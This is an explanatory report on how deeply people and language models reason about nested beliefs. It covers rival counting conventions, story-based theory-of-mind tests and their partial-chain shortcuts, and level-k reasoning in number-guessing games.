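# How deeply people reason about each other's beliefs, and why systems that learn from people model only one or two levels of it

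## What nested belief is and how its depth is counted

A nested belief is a belief about what someone believes, such as "Ann thinks that Bob thinks the key is in the drawer". Psychologists study it as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and use them to predict what others will do. Economists study it in games where the right move depends on what an opponent expects. Linguists study it in cases where a speaker wants a listener to understand something other than the literal meaning of a sentence, and computer scientists study it in machines that have to work out what a person wants by watching that person act.

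Children learn to reason about other people's beliefs in stages. At around four, they understand that someone else can hold a false belief, and between five and seven, that someone can hold a false belief about another person's belief (Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge, 2017, *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*). Keeping up a lie depends on this later step, since the liar has to track what the listener knows about what the liar knows. Researchers still argue over whether chimpanzees and ravens attribute mental states at all, but *Logic in the Lab* (2013), a paper on logical models of social reasoning, reports that it is commonly accepted that no nonhuman animal nests them.

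A household example shows how the layers build up. Ann and Bob keep a spare key in a kitchen drawer. Bob goes out, and Ann moves the key to a hook by the door. That the key is on the hook is a plain fact, with no mental state in it. The layers above it run as follows:

- First order: Bob thinks the key is in the drawer.
- Second order: Ann thinks that Bob thinks the key is in the drawer.
- Third order, if Bob in fact watched her through the window: Bob knows that Ann thinks that Bob thinks the key is in the drawer.
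- Fourth order, if a neighbour, Carla, saw Bob at the window: Carla thinks that Bob knows that Ann thinks that Bob thinks the key is in the drawer.

Each layer can be true or false independently of the ones inside it. Once Bob has looked through the window, he no longer thinks the key is in the drawer, so Ann is now wrong about what he believes, although he is right about what she believes. Carla should answer "the hook" if someone asks her where Bob will look, and "the drawer" if they ask where Ann expects him to look.

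The order of a nested belief is the number of mental states the reasoner attributes, not counting the reasoner's own act of thinking. A reader who works out that Ann thinks that Bob thinks something is handling a second-order belief, while Ann is reasoning at first order because she only attributes a belief to Bob. *Logic in the Lab* defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts about the world, and reasoning of order k+1 as reasoning that models reasoning of order k, whether someone else's or one's own. So if Ann reasons about what Bob thinks she thinks, the thought Bob attributes to her counts as another level.

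### Potential, typical performance and best performance

*Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* (Wilson, Hruby and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several questions about how deeply people can reason about each other's beliefs: how deep recursion can go in principle, how deep people usually go, and how deep they can go at their best.

In grammar, for example, the rules of a language let a speaker put clauses inside clauses without limit. Yet in large collections of real speech and writing, people very rarely go beyond one level of embedding, and the most they manage is two levels in speech and three in writing. These answers are all correct and don't contradict each other, because they describe different aspects of the same ability, namely what the rules allow, what people usually do and the most they manage.

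Adults may be able to follow long chains of beliefs in a story and still look only a step or two ahead in a game. Their best performance also depends on the conditions. Wilson and colleagues expect that people with enough time, motivation and a pen or a spreadsheet could go well past what they manage unaided, though hardly anybody does that in everyday life.

Typical performance also falls short of best performance because people often have to decide for themselves how deeply to reason. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) separates this decision from the next step, drawing the right inference at the chosen depth. The wording of a test question such as "Where does Ann think Bob will look?" sets the depth. When Wagner and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o what order of reasoning such questions required, it was nearly always right. In a game or a conversation, nobody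 specifies the depth, so a person who could follow a long chain of beliefs may never start on one.

### Rival ways of counting

Different fields count the layers differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The most common difference is whether they count the mental state of the person taking the test. Most studies of adults include it, so "I think that Mary thinks" has two levels, while studies of children leave it out and count one, as O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) point out in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*. Order, as defined above, also leaves it out.

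Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) use the adult convention in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. Their example of a fifth-order statement begins "I believe that you think that I imagine" and continues with something you want and something I believe. This report doesn't count the first "I believe", so the statement has four layers, and the fifth-order ability that psychologists often credit to adults is fourth-order here. The two counts differ by only one, but it is easy to make mistakes when converting between them. Street and colleagues equate another team's orders 0 to 4 with their own orders 2 to 5, which matches five orders to four. Adding one to each order gives 1 to 5.

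Game theorists instead count steps of best response. In the level-k model, a level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is level 0, and a level-2 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is level 1. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these levels with a game in which players choose a number up to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects the others to pick about 50 to 55 and therefore suggests 35, without realising that the others are being strategic too. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else started from 60 and worked out 40, and so chooses two-thirds of 40.

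A level-1 player needs a view of what others will do but not of what they believe. A level-2 player attributes one belief to them, and only from level 3 does a player have to consider what others believe about beliefs. A level-k player therefore attributes k − 1 layers of belief to others. Rosemarie Nagel, the economist whose 1995 experiments introduced the model, wrote of first-order beliefs at level 1 and second-order beliefs at level 2 because she also counted the player's own belief, as Gill and Rosokha (2026) recount in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*. They note that much of the literature treats level 0 only as what level-1 players believe about others, not as a type of real player. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) suggests "level-k best response" as a better name for the model.

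Work on artificial agents has borrowed these levels and relabelled them. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), an order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment, and an order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0. The order-1 agent predicts an action, much as a level-1 player does. Wagner and colleagues start counting at −1, for an agent that considers only its own policy.

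Models of communication start from a listener who takes words literally. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the standard version with a speaker who uses a single word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The literal listener, L0, hears "blue" and gives each blue object a probability of one half. The speaker, S1, anticipates this. "Circle" always identifies the blue circle and "blue" does so half the time, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" twice as often as "blue". The pragmatic listener, L1, reasons that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", and so on hearing "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

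The labels vary even within this literature. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, number the same chain consecutively, as L0, S1, L2, S3. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, also write L2 for the pragmatic listener that most papers call L1. They use L1 for a simpler listener who imagines a speaker choosing at random among true words.

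In an assistance game, a person knows a shared goal and a machine must infer it from what the person does. The levels of reasoning start with a literal person, who simply pursues the goal. A literal learner interprets behaviour by assuming the person is literal. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly to inform a literal learner, and a pragmatic learner assumes the person is pedagogic. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the literal person and literal learner the index 0, and the pedagogic person and pragmatic learner the index 1. Raising the index by one therefore adds two turns of reasoning, one by the person and one by the learner.

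The table lines up these schemes by the number of mental states that each reasoner has to attribute.

| Order | Story studies that count the subject's own state | Game player | Communication model | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | level 1 | literal listener | literal person |
| 1 | 2 | level 2 | speaker addressing a literal listener | literal learner |
| 2 | 3 | level 3 | pragmatic listener | pedagogic person |
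| 3 | 4 | level 4 | speaker addressing a pragmatic listener | pragmatic learner |

Only the conversion between the two left-hand columns is exact. The others depend on what is at the bottom of the chain. Recursion depth is the number of times a model alternates between one party reasoning about the other and the reverse. By that measure, a level-2 player, a pragmatic listener and a pedagogic person all have depth 2. But the level-2 player attributes one mental state and the other two attribute two, because a level-0 player has no belief worth attributing, whereas a literal listener arrives at an interpretation and a literal person has a goal. The right-hand column also mixes kinds of mental state, since a goal is not a belief.

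The game column is also inexact. In the cognitive hierarchy, a variant of the level-k model, a player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels, so a level-2 player attributes a belief to some opponents and none to the rest. A player's choice also doesn't show that the player reasoned about mental states. Wilson and colleagues observe that neuroscientists usually interpret such behaviour as reasoning about minds, while economists studying much the same games assume only that players model each other's strategies. They add that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which interpretation is right.

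These differences matter when one field borrows a depth limit from another. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) limits a reader's recursion depth to 2 because players in games rarely go deeper. It then compares that limit with the number of words such as "says" or "believes" nested in a sentence. But a level-2 player attributes only one belief, while a sentence with two such nested verbs reports two, so the evidence from games does not by itself show how many nested verbs a reader can follow.

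### Why each layer costs more

Wilson and colleagues use hide-and-seek to show how quickly the possibilities multiply. Two players have two hiding places to think about, and a spectator wonders what is in their minds. At level 1 there are four possibilities, since either player may have either place in mind. At level 2 each of these splits in two, because the player may think that the other has the same place in mind or the other one. For A people, L possible belief contents and R levels, the number of possibilities is

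A·L·(A·L − L)^(R−1)

The first factor, A·L, counts every pairing of a person with a content. Each further layer must belong to one of the other A − 1 people and can take any of L contents, so it multiplies the total by (A − 1)·L, or A·L − L. With two people and two contents, the total doubles with each further layer, from 4 at level 1 to 64 at level 5. With three people and two contents, it quadruples, from 6 at level 1 to 1,536 at level 5 and 393,216 at level 9.

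This count is the number of possible combinations, not a measure of how much work people do. Someone who has just read a story can rule out most of them at once, and Wilson and colleagues accept that earlier researchers may never have meant that people consider them all. Still, the count is a reason to be surprised when people find a level-5 question easy, and to ask how they reached the answer.

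Following even a single path through the space takes effort. Arslan and colleagues consider a child who has to say where Mary thinks John will look for some chocolate, when Mary has moved it and does not know that John saw her. The child has to work out that John knows the new place, that Mary does not know this, that Mary remembers where John had put the chocolate, and that she therefore expects him to look there. In their account, working memory holds one chunk of information at a time, so the child must store each result and retrieve it later, and may lose it or retrieve the wrong one. With practice, the steps merge into one rule. Reasoning at a given depth would then take less effort in familiar situations than in new ones, a difference the formula leaves out.

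### Best responses, fixed points and the need to assume a depth

A best response is the action or policy with the highest payoff, given a belief about the other party. If U is the payoff, a learner's best response to a person's policy H is the policy R that maximizes U(H, R).

A fixed point is a pair of strategies or interpretations that another round of mutual reasoning would not change. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) studies the limit that a speaker's and a listener's strategies approach as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

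A system that learns from people has to assume some depth, because the same behaviour means different things at different depths. Milli and Dragan describe a robot that knows pavement is always allowed and must find out whether it may also walk on the grass. It sees a person walk on the pavement. A literal person who was free to use the grass would take either route equally often, so the walk is weak evidence that the grass is forbidden, raising the probability from one-half to two-thirds. A pedagogic person would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so the same walk establishes that it is forbidden. The robot cannot tell from the path which sort of person took it. A designer could let the system weigh several depths, but would still have to choose a starting probability for each.

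## Tests of nested belief in stories

The highest estimates of how deeply people can reason about each other's beliefs come from tests that use short stories. Participants read or hear about a few characters, then judge statements about what one character thinks another thinks, and so on. Because the questions set the depth, these tests measure how many levels people can follow, not how many they would use unprompted.

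Psychologists concluded from such tests that most adults manage four or five levels and that a sizeable minority manage six to eight. People rarely get past one or two levels in grammar or in strategic games, so reasoning about minds looked like an exception to a general limit on recursive thinking. Wilson and colleagues dispute this conclusion, which they note other researchers have used to explain how human communication works, how people keep up complex social networks, and why religion and fiction exist.

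### The Imposing Memory Task

Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall introduced the method in 1998, with a test that psychologists now call the Imposing Memory Task. An experimenter reads a story aloud, and participants choose between two answers to each question. Some questions are about the characters' mental states, and others check that participants remember the facts of the story.

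*Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) summarises the early results. In a 1998 study, accuracy fell from 85% on questions with four levels of nested belief to below 50% on questions with five, although it stayed above 90% on factual questions of up to six levels. At five levels of belief, participants did no better than if they had guessed between two answers. In 2007, Stiller and Dunbar tested people on up to eight levels and found that the level at which they failed followed a bell curve centred on four.

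These levels do not count the participant's own belief. Street and colleagues do count it, so when they cite the same early studies for fifth-order ability, they mean what is called fourth-order here.

Oesch and Dunbar (2017) produced the most elaborate version. In one of their stories, three housemates, Frank, Betty and Brian, need some shopping, and Frank gets to the supermarket without the list. Participants judged whether statements with up to nine levels were true or false. One three-level statement was about whether Betty knew that Brian was worried Frank might think him stupid. The most common maximum was five levels. In this study and in Stiller and Dunbar's, people often did better on questions about mental states than on questions about memory or nested grammar, which added to the impression that reasoning about minds was special.

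People who score highly on these tests also tend to have larger social networks, cooperate more and have more grey matter in brain areas associated with social ability. So the tests seem to measure something that matters in social life. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this may be people's willingness to engage with complicated social material, rather than the number of levels they can handle.

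Scores at five levels also vary a good deal between studies. Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, gave the task in Italian to 110 people in three groups, with average ages of about 15, 18 and 23. They got 99%, 97%, 84%, 87% and 85% right from the first level to the fifth, whereas Kinderman's participants were guessing at the fifth. Not every story had a five-level question, so a single easy or awkward one could change the fifth-level score a lot.

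### Success up to seven levels

In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady and colleagues found faults in many of the 50 mental-state questions they examined from the Imposing Memory Task. In thirteen, the mental states did not form a single chain. One of these, meant to test four levels, was about whether Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward, that Edward wanted to marry Susan, and that Jim would have liked to marry Susan as well. A participant can check these claims one at a time, and none has more than two levels. Seven questions could not be answered from the story, such as one about whether a known prankster had meant to play a trick. The mental-state questions also had more complicated grammar than the factual ones, so comparing the two did not isolate reasoning about minds.

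O'Grady and colleagues thought these faults might make people seem worse at following nested beliefs than they are. They wrote four new stories, each with seven levels of nested mental states and seven levels of something else, such as possession ("Portia's dog Fido's ball"). Sixty-six students in Edinburgh watched the stories on film, either acted out or told by a narrator. For each question, they chose which of two further clips fitted the story. They could watch the story as often as they liked before the questions but could not go back to it after that.

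The students got about 90% of the questions right. Their accuracy did not fall measurably from the first level to the seventh, and questions about minds were no harder than the others. Their confidence did fall with depth, but only on questions about minds. They also replayed the clips more often at higher levels, except on questions about minds when the clips showed actors. O'Grady and colleagues took this as a tentative sign that people follow nested beliefs easily in a natural setting. They compared this ability with vision, which is complicated to describe but takes no effort.

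Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in writing with 117 students. People who saw two versions of a statement could spot the difference and think only about that, so the researchers showed about half of the participants one version and asked whether it was true. Accuracy was 81% in this stricter format and 85% in the original one, and both groups beat chance at all seven levels. In the original format, accuracy on questions about minds fell slightly with depth, which it had not done in Edinburgh. The researchers also checked whether people were getting answers from other questions, since a long statement often contains the answer to a shorter one. Participants in the stricter format got 79% right on the first question after a story, when no earlier question could have given them the answer.

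The stricter format still allows one shortcut. In one five-level question, the choice was between Megan knowing that Stephen knows something about Elaine's beliefs and Megan knowing that Stephen does not know it. Because nobody can know something false, a participant who ignores Megan and works out only what Stephen knows will get the right answer, whether they see both versions or just one.

### Partial-chain reasoning

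Wilson and colleagues' objection centres on this type of shortcut, which they call partial-chain reasoning. People answer a question about a long nested belief by working out only part of the chain. They may start with the first character and stop early, or start with the last and never get back to the first. Wilson and colleagues argue that in a fair test, anyone who does this should get the answer wrong. The standard false-belief tests for children already work that way.

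Their main example is a nine-level statement from Oesch and Dunbar's shopping story. It begins "Frank realised that Betty wanted Brian to think that Frank believed" and adds five more mental states before mentioning the food. The correct answer is "false". Cutting the chain short after one to eight steps, from either end, gives 16 simpler statements. Two are true: that Frank realised he should buy free-range food, and that Betty wanted him to. The other 14 are false, like the full statement. Someone who stops at the second step from either end will therefore answer a ninth-order question correctly.

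Wilson and colleagues count similar problems in more than half of the questions in Oesch and Dunbar's study and in O'Grady's. The rest have other weaknesses, such as unclear pronouns or stories that don't make clear what the characters know about each other. The number of possible combinations of beliefs grows so quickly with each level that Wilson and colleagues had reason to doubt that people were working through all of them.

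They wrote two new stories in which the characters' beliefs differ much more. In one, Peter and Mary are playing in a garden while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. Peter puts his drawing in a box and goes to the toilet. Mary hides it behind a bush as a trick and turns her back. The wind then blows it under the family car, and all three adults see this but Mary does not. Mum goes in to answer the door. Dad tells Mary that he and Gran saw the drawing blow away, and that she should take it to the kitchen. Gran goes with her and, on the way, suggests the study instead. Mary then meets Peter, and they press the drawing in a heavy book and leave it on a shelf in the living room. Later, Peter moves it to his bedroom and tells Mum.

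Participants answer the question "Where does Peter think Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the picture ..." by choosing from seven places. Each wrong answer is the place someone would choose if they followed only one particular part of the chain of beliefs.

| Part of the chain | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gran | Study | She suggested it |
| Dad → Gran | Kitchen | He did not hear the change of plan |
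| Mum → Dad → Gran | Under the car | She went indoors just after they all saw it blow there |
| Mary → Mum → Dad → Gran | Behind the bush | Nobody has told her that Mum saw the wind move it |
| Peter → Mary → Mum → Dad → Gran (full chain) | Little box | He left it there with everyone watching and does not know about the trick |
| Peter | Bedroom | He moved it there |
| Peter → Mary | Living room | They left it there together |

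A participant who starts with Peter and stops at Mum, or at Dad, still reaches the right answer, the little box. Wilson and colleagues could not remove these two shortcuts without making the story much longer, so the test still slightly overstates how well people follow nested beliefs.

### Results with the new stories

In the first experiment, Wilson and colleagues analysed the answers of 66 people in the UK. Each person answered one five-level question about each of four stories, two adapted from Oesch and Dunbar and two new. The story stayed on the screen while they answered. Each question had seven possible answers, so guessing would give 14.3% correct rather than 50%. People got 80% right on the adapted stories and 17% on the new ones. (Two sentences in the paper's statistical results reverse this difference, but the percentages, the abstract and the discussion are all consistent.) Half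 of the participants could earn a $4 bonus for getting everything right, but this made no significant difference.

One of the old stories shows why people did so well. Gavin is rude to three other candidates before a job interview, and all of them notice. The question begins "Gavin knows that Peter understands that Fiona supposes that Gavin knows that Sophie thinks", and the right answer is that Gavin should be less condescending. A reader who follows only part of this chain, starting from either end, reaches the same answer.

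The second experiment used only the new stories, with 30 people in each of two groups. The group without help got 15% right, which is about what guessing would give. Wilson and colleagues offered people in the other group £10 for a perfect score, suggested they use pen and paper, and told them to take their time. This group also got an easy practice story, and each five-level question was preceded by simpler ones, first about Gran alone, then about Dad and Gran, and so on. They got 45% right.

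Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If everyone who did not know the answer had picked one at random, 45% correct would mean about 36% of people knew it, and 17% correct would mean only about 3% did. This correction is rough because people who stop partway through a chain are not choosing at random.

Even with help, most people answered correctly for both stories only at levels 1 and 2. At level 5, 19 of the 30 people with help were right about the garden story, but only 8 were right about a longer story set in a restaurant kitchen. So some adults can follow a five-level chain if they have time, a method and a reason to try. Because these 30 people got all the help at once, the experiment cannot show which part of it mattered.

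### Whether the new stories are too hard

Wilson and colleagues considered whether their stories may underestimate people's ability. The new stories have five characters where the old ones have four, and the kitchen story is 459 words long, while the others are under 300. Adults also made mistakes on two-level questions, although many five- and six-year-olds pass tests at that level. They attribute these mistakes to the amount of detail in their stories, which have enough characters and events for five levels, while a children's story has only what a two-level question needs. Readers therefore have a lot to sort out even when the question is simple.

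But participants also had several advantages. They could reread the story without a time limit, which most earlier studies did not allow, and the analysis excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Two of the eight partial chains still gave the right answer. The questions were also solvable, since with help people beat chance at every level up to the fifth on the garden story.

Most adults therefore probably cannot handle five levels unaided. But the new stories differ from the old ones in length and number of characters as well as in the shortcuts they allow, so their extra complexity may explain some of the drop from 80% to 17%.

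Logic puzzles give a partial check because they need no complicated plot. *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles*, by Minculescu, Top and colleagues, used variations on a puzzle called "Cheryl's Birthday". Cheryl lists ten possible dates for her birthday, then tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. In the second-order version, the solver has to think about what Bernard learns from what Albert does not know. Albert says he doesn't know the date, and Bernard replies that he didn't know either but now does. The month can't be June, because June 14 is the only June date on the list and Albert would have known the answer. With June ruled out, the only day that appears just once is the 14th, in September, so Cheryl's birthday is September 14.

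The 42 students who finished all eight puzzles had pen and paper and twelve answers to choose from. They took an average of 131 seconds on first-order puzzles, 194 on second-order ones and about 260 on third- and fourth-order ones, and they made more mistakes as the order rose. Half got at least four puzzles right, and five students got none right. These results fit Wilson and colleagues' view that each layer takes effort, and are hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow nested beliefs as easily as they see. But the puzzles also require careful elimination, so they do not measure only reasoning about minds.

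Researchers who favour the higher figures have continued to report them. Jones and colleagues describe their replication as robust support for seven levels, and Street and colleagues, who include Dunbar, repeat the claim that most adults reach at least fifth order by their count. Neither paper discusses Wilson and colleagues' objection. The strongest argument for the higher figures is still O'Grady and colleagues' claim that the right and wrong versions of some statements differ only in the first mental verb, so participants have to understand everything after it. This holds for questions where the difference does come first, but in the five-level question about Megan it comes second.

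If people do find long chains hard, they must cope some other way in everyday life. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people often work out only part of the chain, because that is usually enough. This works when everyone believes much the same thing, as in the story about Gavin, but fails when their beliefs differ. Novels and plays may also establish one character's belief before adding another's, as the second experiment did, so that the audience never has to work out the whole chain at once.

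### Working memory, grammar and adolescence

Arslan and colleagues tested their working-memory account with 89 Turkish children between the ages of four and eight. The best predictor of whether a child could handle a second-order false belief was a listening task in which they had to process sentences and remember words at the same time. Remembering a list of words predicted this less well. Arslan and colleagues also describe an experiment by McKinnon and Moscovitch in which young adults had no trouble with second-order questions when answering them was their only task. When they also had to do a demanding memory task, they did worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

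The link with working memory is weaker in older participants. Valle and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between working memory and total scores on the Imposing Memory Task, which means working memory accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Forgetting the story does not seem to be the main difficulty either. Street and colleagues let some participants keep the text in view while they answered, and it made no significant difference.

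Grammar matters too, but it is not clear how. In Arslan and colleagues' study, children who understood phrases such as "the monkey that is pushing a sheep that is pushing a monkey", which have the same nested structure but do not mention anyone's thoughts, were also better at second-order beliefs. Working memory remained the main predictor when the researchers considered both. For adults, Oesch and Dunbar proposed that skill at reasoning about minds supports complex grammar up to about the fifth order, and that grammar supports reasoning about minds beyond that. Their evidence is a correlation, which does little to show the direction of influence.

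Valle and colleagues also wrote a new third-order test, about three brothers and an object that someone moves. Participants had to predict where one brother would look and explain why. The same participants who got 84% of the three-level questions right on the Imposing Memory Task scored 0.40 out of 1.5 on the new test's third-order questions, compared with 0.87 on its second-order question. The young adults did better overall than both groups of teenagers, even after the researchers adjusted for memory and language comprehension. On the Imposing Memory Task, the same adjustment eliminated the difference between age groups.

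Valle and colleagues conclude that third-order reasoning continues to develop into early adulthood. The oldest group had only 20 people, all from a university, while the teenagers came from high schools, so the difference may not be entirely due to age. A more serious problem is that the correlation between the two tests was only 0.20 at three levels, and it was no longer significant after adjusting for memory and comprehension. If both tests measured how deeply a person can nest beliefs, the same people should have done well on both.

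### Language models and the depth of a question

Researchers now give story tests to language models and have gathered new data from people for comparison. Street and colleagues collected the largest set, 29,259 responses from UK adults. Each person read one of seven stories and judged one statement as true or false. People scored 96% on statements labelled second order, 93% on third, 82% on fourth, 98% on fifth and 82% on sixth. GPT-4, tested around the end of 2023, scored 89% overall, compared with 90% for people.

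For the human figures, Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct if more than half of the people who saw it chose the right answer, so the figures don't show the share of people who answered correctly. About 50 people saw each version of a statement. If each person had only a 60% chance of being right, the majority would still have been right about nine times out of ten. A score of 98% is therefore very weak evidence of what a typical adult can do.

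According to *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the labels also overstate how deeply the statements nest mental states. Many of the statements join separate claims, like the old question about Simon and Betty. Statements labelled sixth order, the highest level, contain chains of only three or four characters' mental states.

The more basic problem is that a long chain may not require much reasoning. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and each can see the others watching. The answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is simply where the cake went. You and colleagues measure this with what they call effective order. They take the chain one name at a time (Amy, then Amy and Ben, and so on) and find the latest event that settles each of these shorter questions. If s_j is the event that settles the first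 j names in a chain of k, then

effective order = number of different events among s_1, …, s_k

The cake question has four layers but an effective order of 1. The garden question has five layers and an effective order of 3, because a single event, Peter putting the drawing in the box, settles the last three steps. The measure covers only chains that start with the first character, so it misses the shortcuts from the other end that Wilson and colleagues blocked.

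When they applied this measure to Street and colleagues' statements, using a language model to identify the events, the average effective order at the five labelled levels was 1.00, 1.07, 1.50, 1.50 and 2.00. The statements labelled fourth and fifth order both averaged 1.50. This may explain why people did better on the fifth-order statements, a result that made Street and colleagues wonder whether a new mental process switches on at that depth. Tests designed for machines have the same weakness. In one called Hi-ToM, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions have an effective order of 4.

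You and colleagues then wrote stories in which every layer depends on a different event, along with control questions that had the same number of layers but allowed a shortcut. Wilson and colleagues' design did not allow a comparison of the two kinds of question within the same stories. Twenty people answered questions about three of the stories. On fourth-order questions, they got 42% of the controls right but only 7% of the questions without a shortcut. At second order, the figures were 77% and 32%. There was no such gap at third or fifth order. People could not reread the stories and got only 58% right even on first-order questions, so the low scores partly reflect a heavy load on memory. Still, the gap at fourth order is direct evidence that shortcuts can raise people's scores.

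The effect on language models was similar. Four current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 74% on first-order questions without shortcuts and 20% on fourth-order ones when they answered straight away. When they could reason at length first, they reached about 60% at fourth order and 58% at fifth. GPT-4, a much weaker model, had scored 93% on Street and colleagues' hardest statements, but those were true-or-false questions, so guessing would have given 50%. You and colleagues' questions had no answer options. When the same questions came with seven options, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34% to 92%, although GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed.

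A language model can succeed at four levels without reasoning the way people do. Jones and colleagues gave their stories to a version of GPT-3, an older model, and checked which of two continuations it rated as more likely. It scored 86% on the first four levels, close to people's 87%, but did no better than chance on the fifth to seventh. Its preferences were only weakly related to which questions people found easy. People still beat chance after the researchers controlled for those preferences, so they were not relying only on which words tend to go together.

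The models' mistakes also suggest partial-chain reasoning. You et al. examined two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions without shortcuts, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. When the researchers hid one paragraph of the story at a time, these mistakes usually depended most on the paragraph that settled the shorter question. Children make a similar mistake. Minculescu et al. cite earlier work showing that five-year-olds who cannot yet reason at second order mostly give the first-order answer, rather than saying where the object really is.

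## Depth of reasoning in laboratory games

In a game, unlike in a story test, people have to decide for themselves how deeply to reason, and the move they choose can show how deeply they did.

Economists most often use the guessing game for this, in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players might pick anything, their guesses average about 50, so a level-1 player picks 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. In general,

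level-k guess = 50 × (2/3)^k

The guesses get closer to 0 with each level, but no finite level reaches it. If everyone picked 0, nobody could gain by switching to another number, so 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium.

The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which entrants try to pick the faces that other entrants will find prettiest. He thought that some people reason to the fourth or fifth degree, or higher. In his version, players try to match the average choice, so a level-1 player and a level-5 player would make the same choice. When the target is two-thirds of the average, players at different levels pick different numbers.

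### The first experiments

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 students, who played for a prize of 20 German marks, about $13. In the sessions where the target was two-thirds of the average guess, the 67 players' first guesses averaged 36.7, and nobody picked 0.

To test whether guesses clustered near the predicted numbers, she set a range around each one: 30 to 37 for level 1, 20 to 25 for level 2 and 13 to 16 for level 3. Almost half of the guesses fell in the ranges for levels 1 and 2, and few fell between them. Only 6–10% of players were at level 3 or higher.

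She also changed the multiplier, which tests whether people pick 33 simply because they like the number. When the target was half the average, level-1 and level-2 players should pick 25 and 12.5, and the average guess fell to 27. When the target was four-thirds of the average, they should pick 66.7 and 88.9, and the average guess rose to 60. In both versions, more guesses fell near the predicted numbers than chance would explain.

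Stopping at level 2 was also close to the best strategy. Two-thirds of the actual average was about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to one who stopped at level 2.

Each group played four rounds and saw everyone's numbers after each one. In the two-thirds sessions, the median guess started between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. When Nagel counted steps of reasoning from the previous round's average, two steps remained the most common depth in every round. Counting from 50 would make a guess of 10 level 4 and suggest that players had learned to reason more deeply, but they had no reason to start from 50 once they had seen the previous average. Nagel found a simpler explanation for most of the changes: players who had aimed too high in one round aimed lower in the next, relative to the last average, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. Gill and Rosokha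 cite several later studies that found people moving to higher levels with experience.

### Newspaper readers

The students had only a few minutes to think and not much to win. In 1997, three publications invited their readers to play for bigger prizes and gave them a week or two to decide. The *Financial Times* offered two business-class flights to New York or Chicago, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* about $800, and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* about $600. About 7,900 people entered.

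Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared the three contests with each other and with 14 smaller experiments. The readers' guesses averaged 18.9, 25.5 and 22.1, well below the students' 36.7. In all three contests, the most popular choices were around 33, around 22, and 0 or 1. There was no clear peak between level 3 and the equilibrium. In the comments that readers sent in, the researchers found nobody who had stopped at exactly four steps, because people either stopped earlier or saw that the steps go on forever.

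People who worked out that the equilibrium was 0 did not always pick it. The researchers took 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had described every step of the reasoning that leads to the equilibrium. Only 21 picked a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 picked higher numbers because they did not expect everybody else to reason that far. The average for all 50 was 6.

Other readers tested the game before entering. Twenty-one *Spektrum* entrants said they had tried it on friends, relatives or a school class. Half of them picked a number between 12 and 17, the range that contained all three winning numbers, compared with only 14% of all entrants. One man ran his own contest on the internet with 150 players and found that the winning number was 14.8. He then entered 14.2 in the *Spektrum* contest, where the winner had picked 14.7.

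To estimate how many people were at each level, Nagel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats the guesses as a mixture of several clusters and some random numbers. They estimated the centres of the clusters for levels 1 to 3 from the guesses instead of fixing them in advance. For newspaper readers, the centres were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the predicted 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. The share of people in each cluster varied widely between groups.

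| Group | People | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Students in class | 138 | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Students at home | 119 | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Internet newsgroup | 150 | 25% | 12% | 19% | 13% | 30% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
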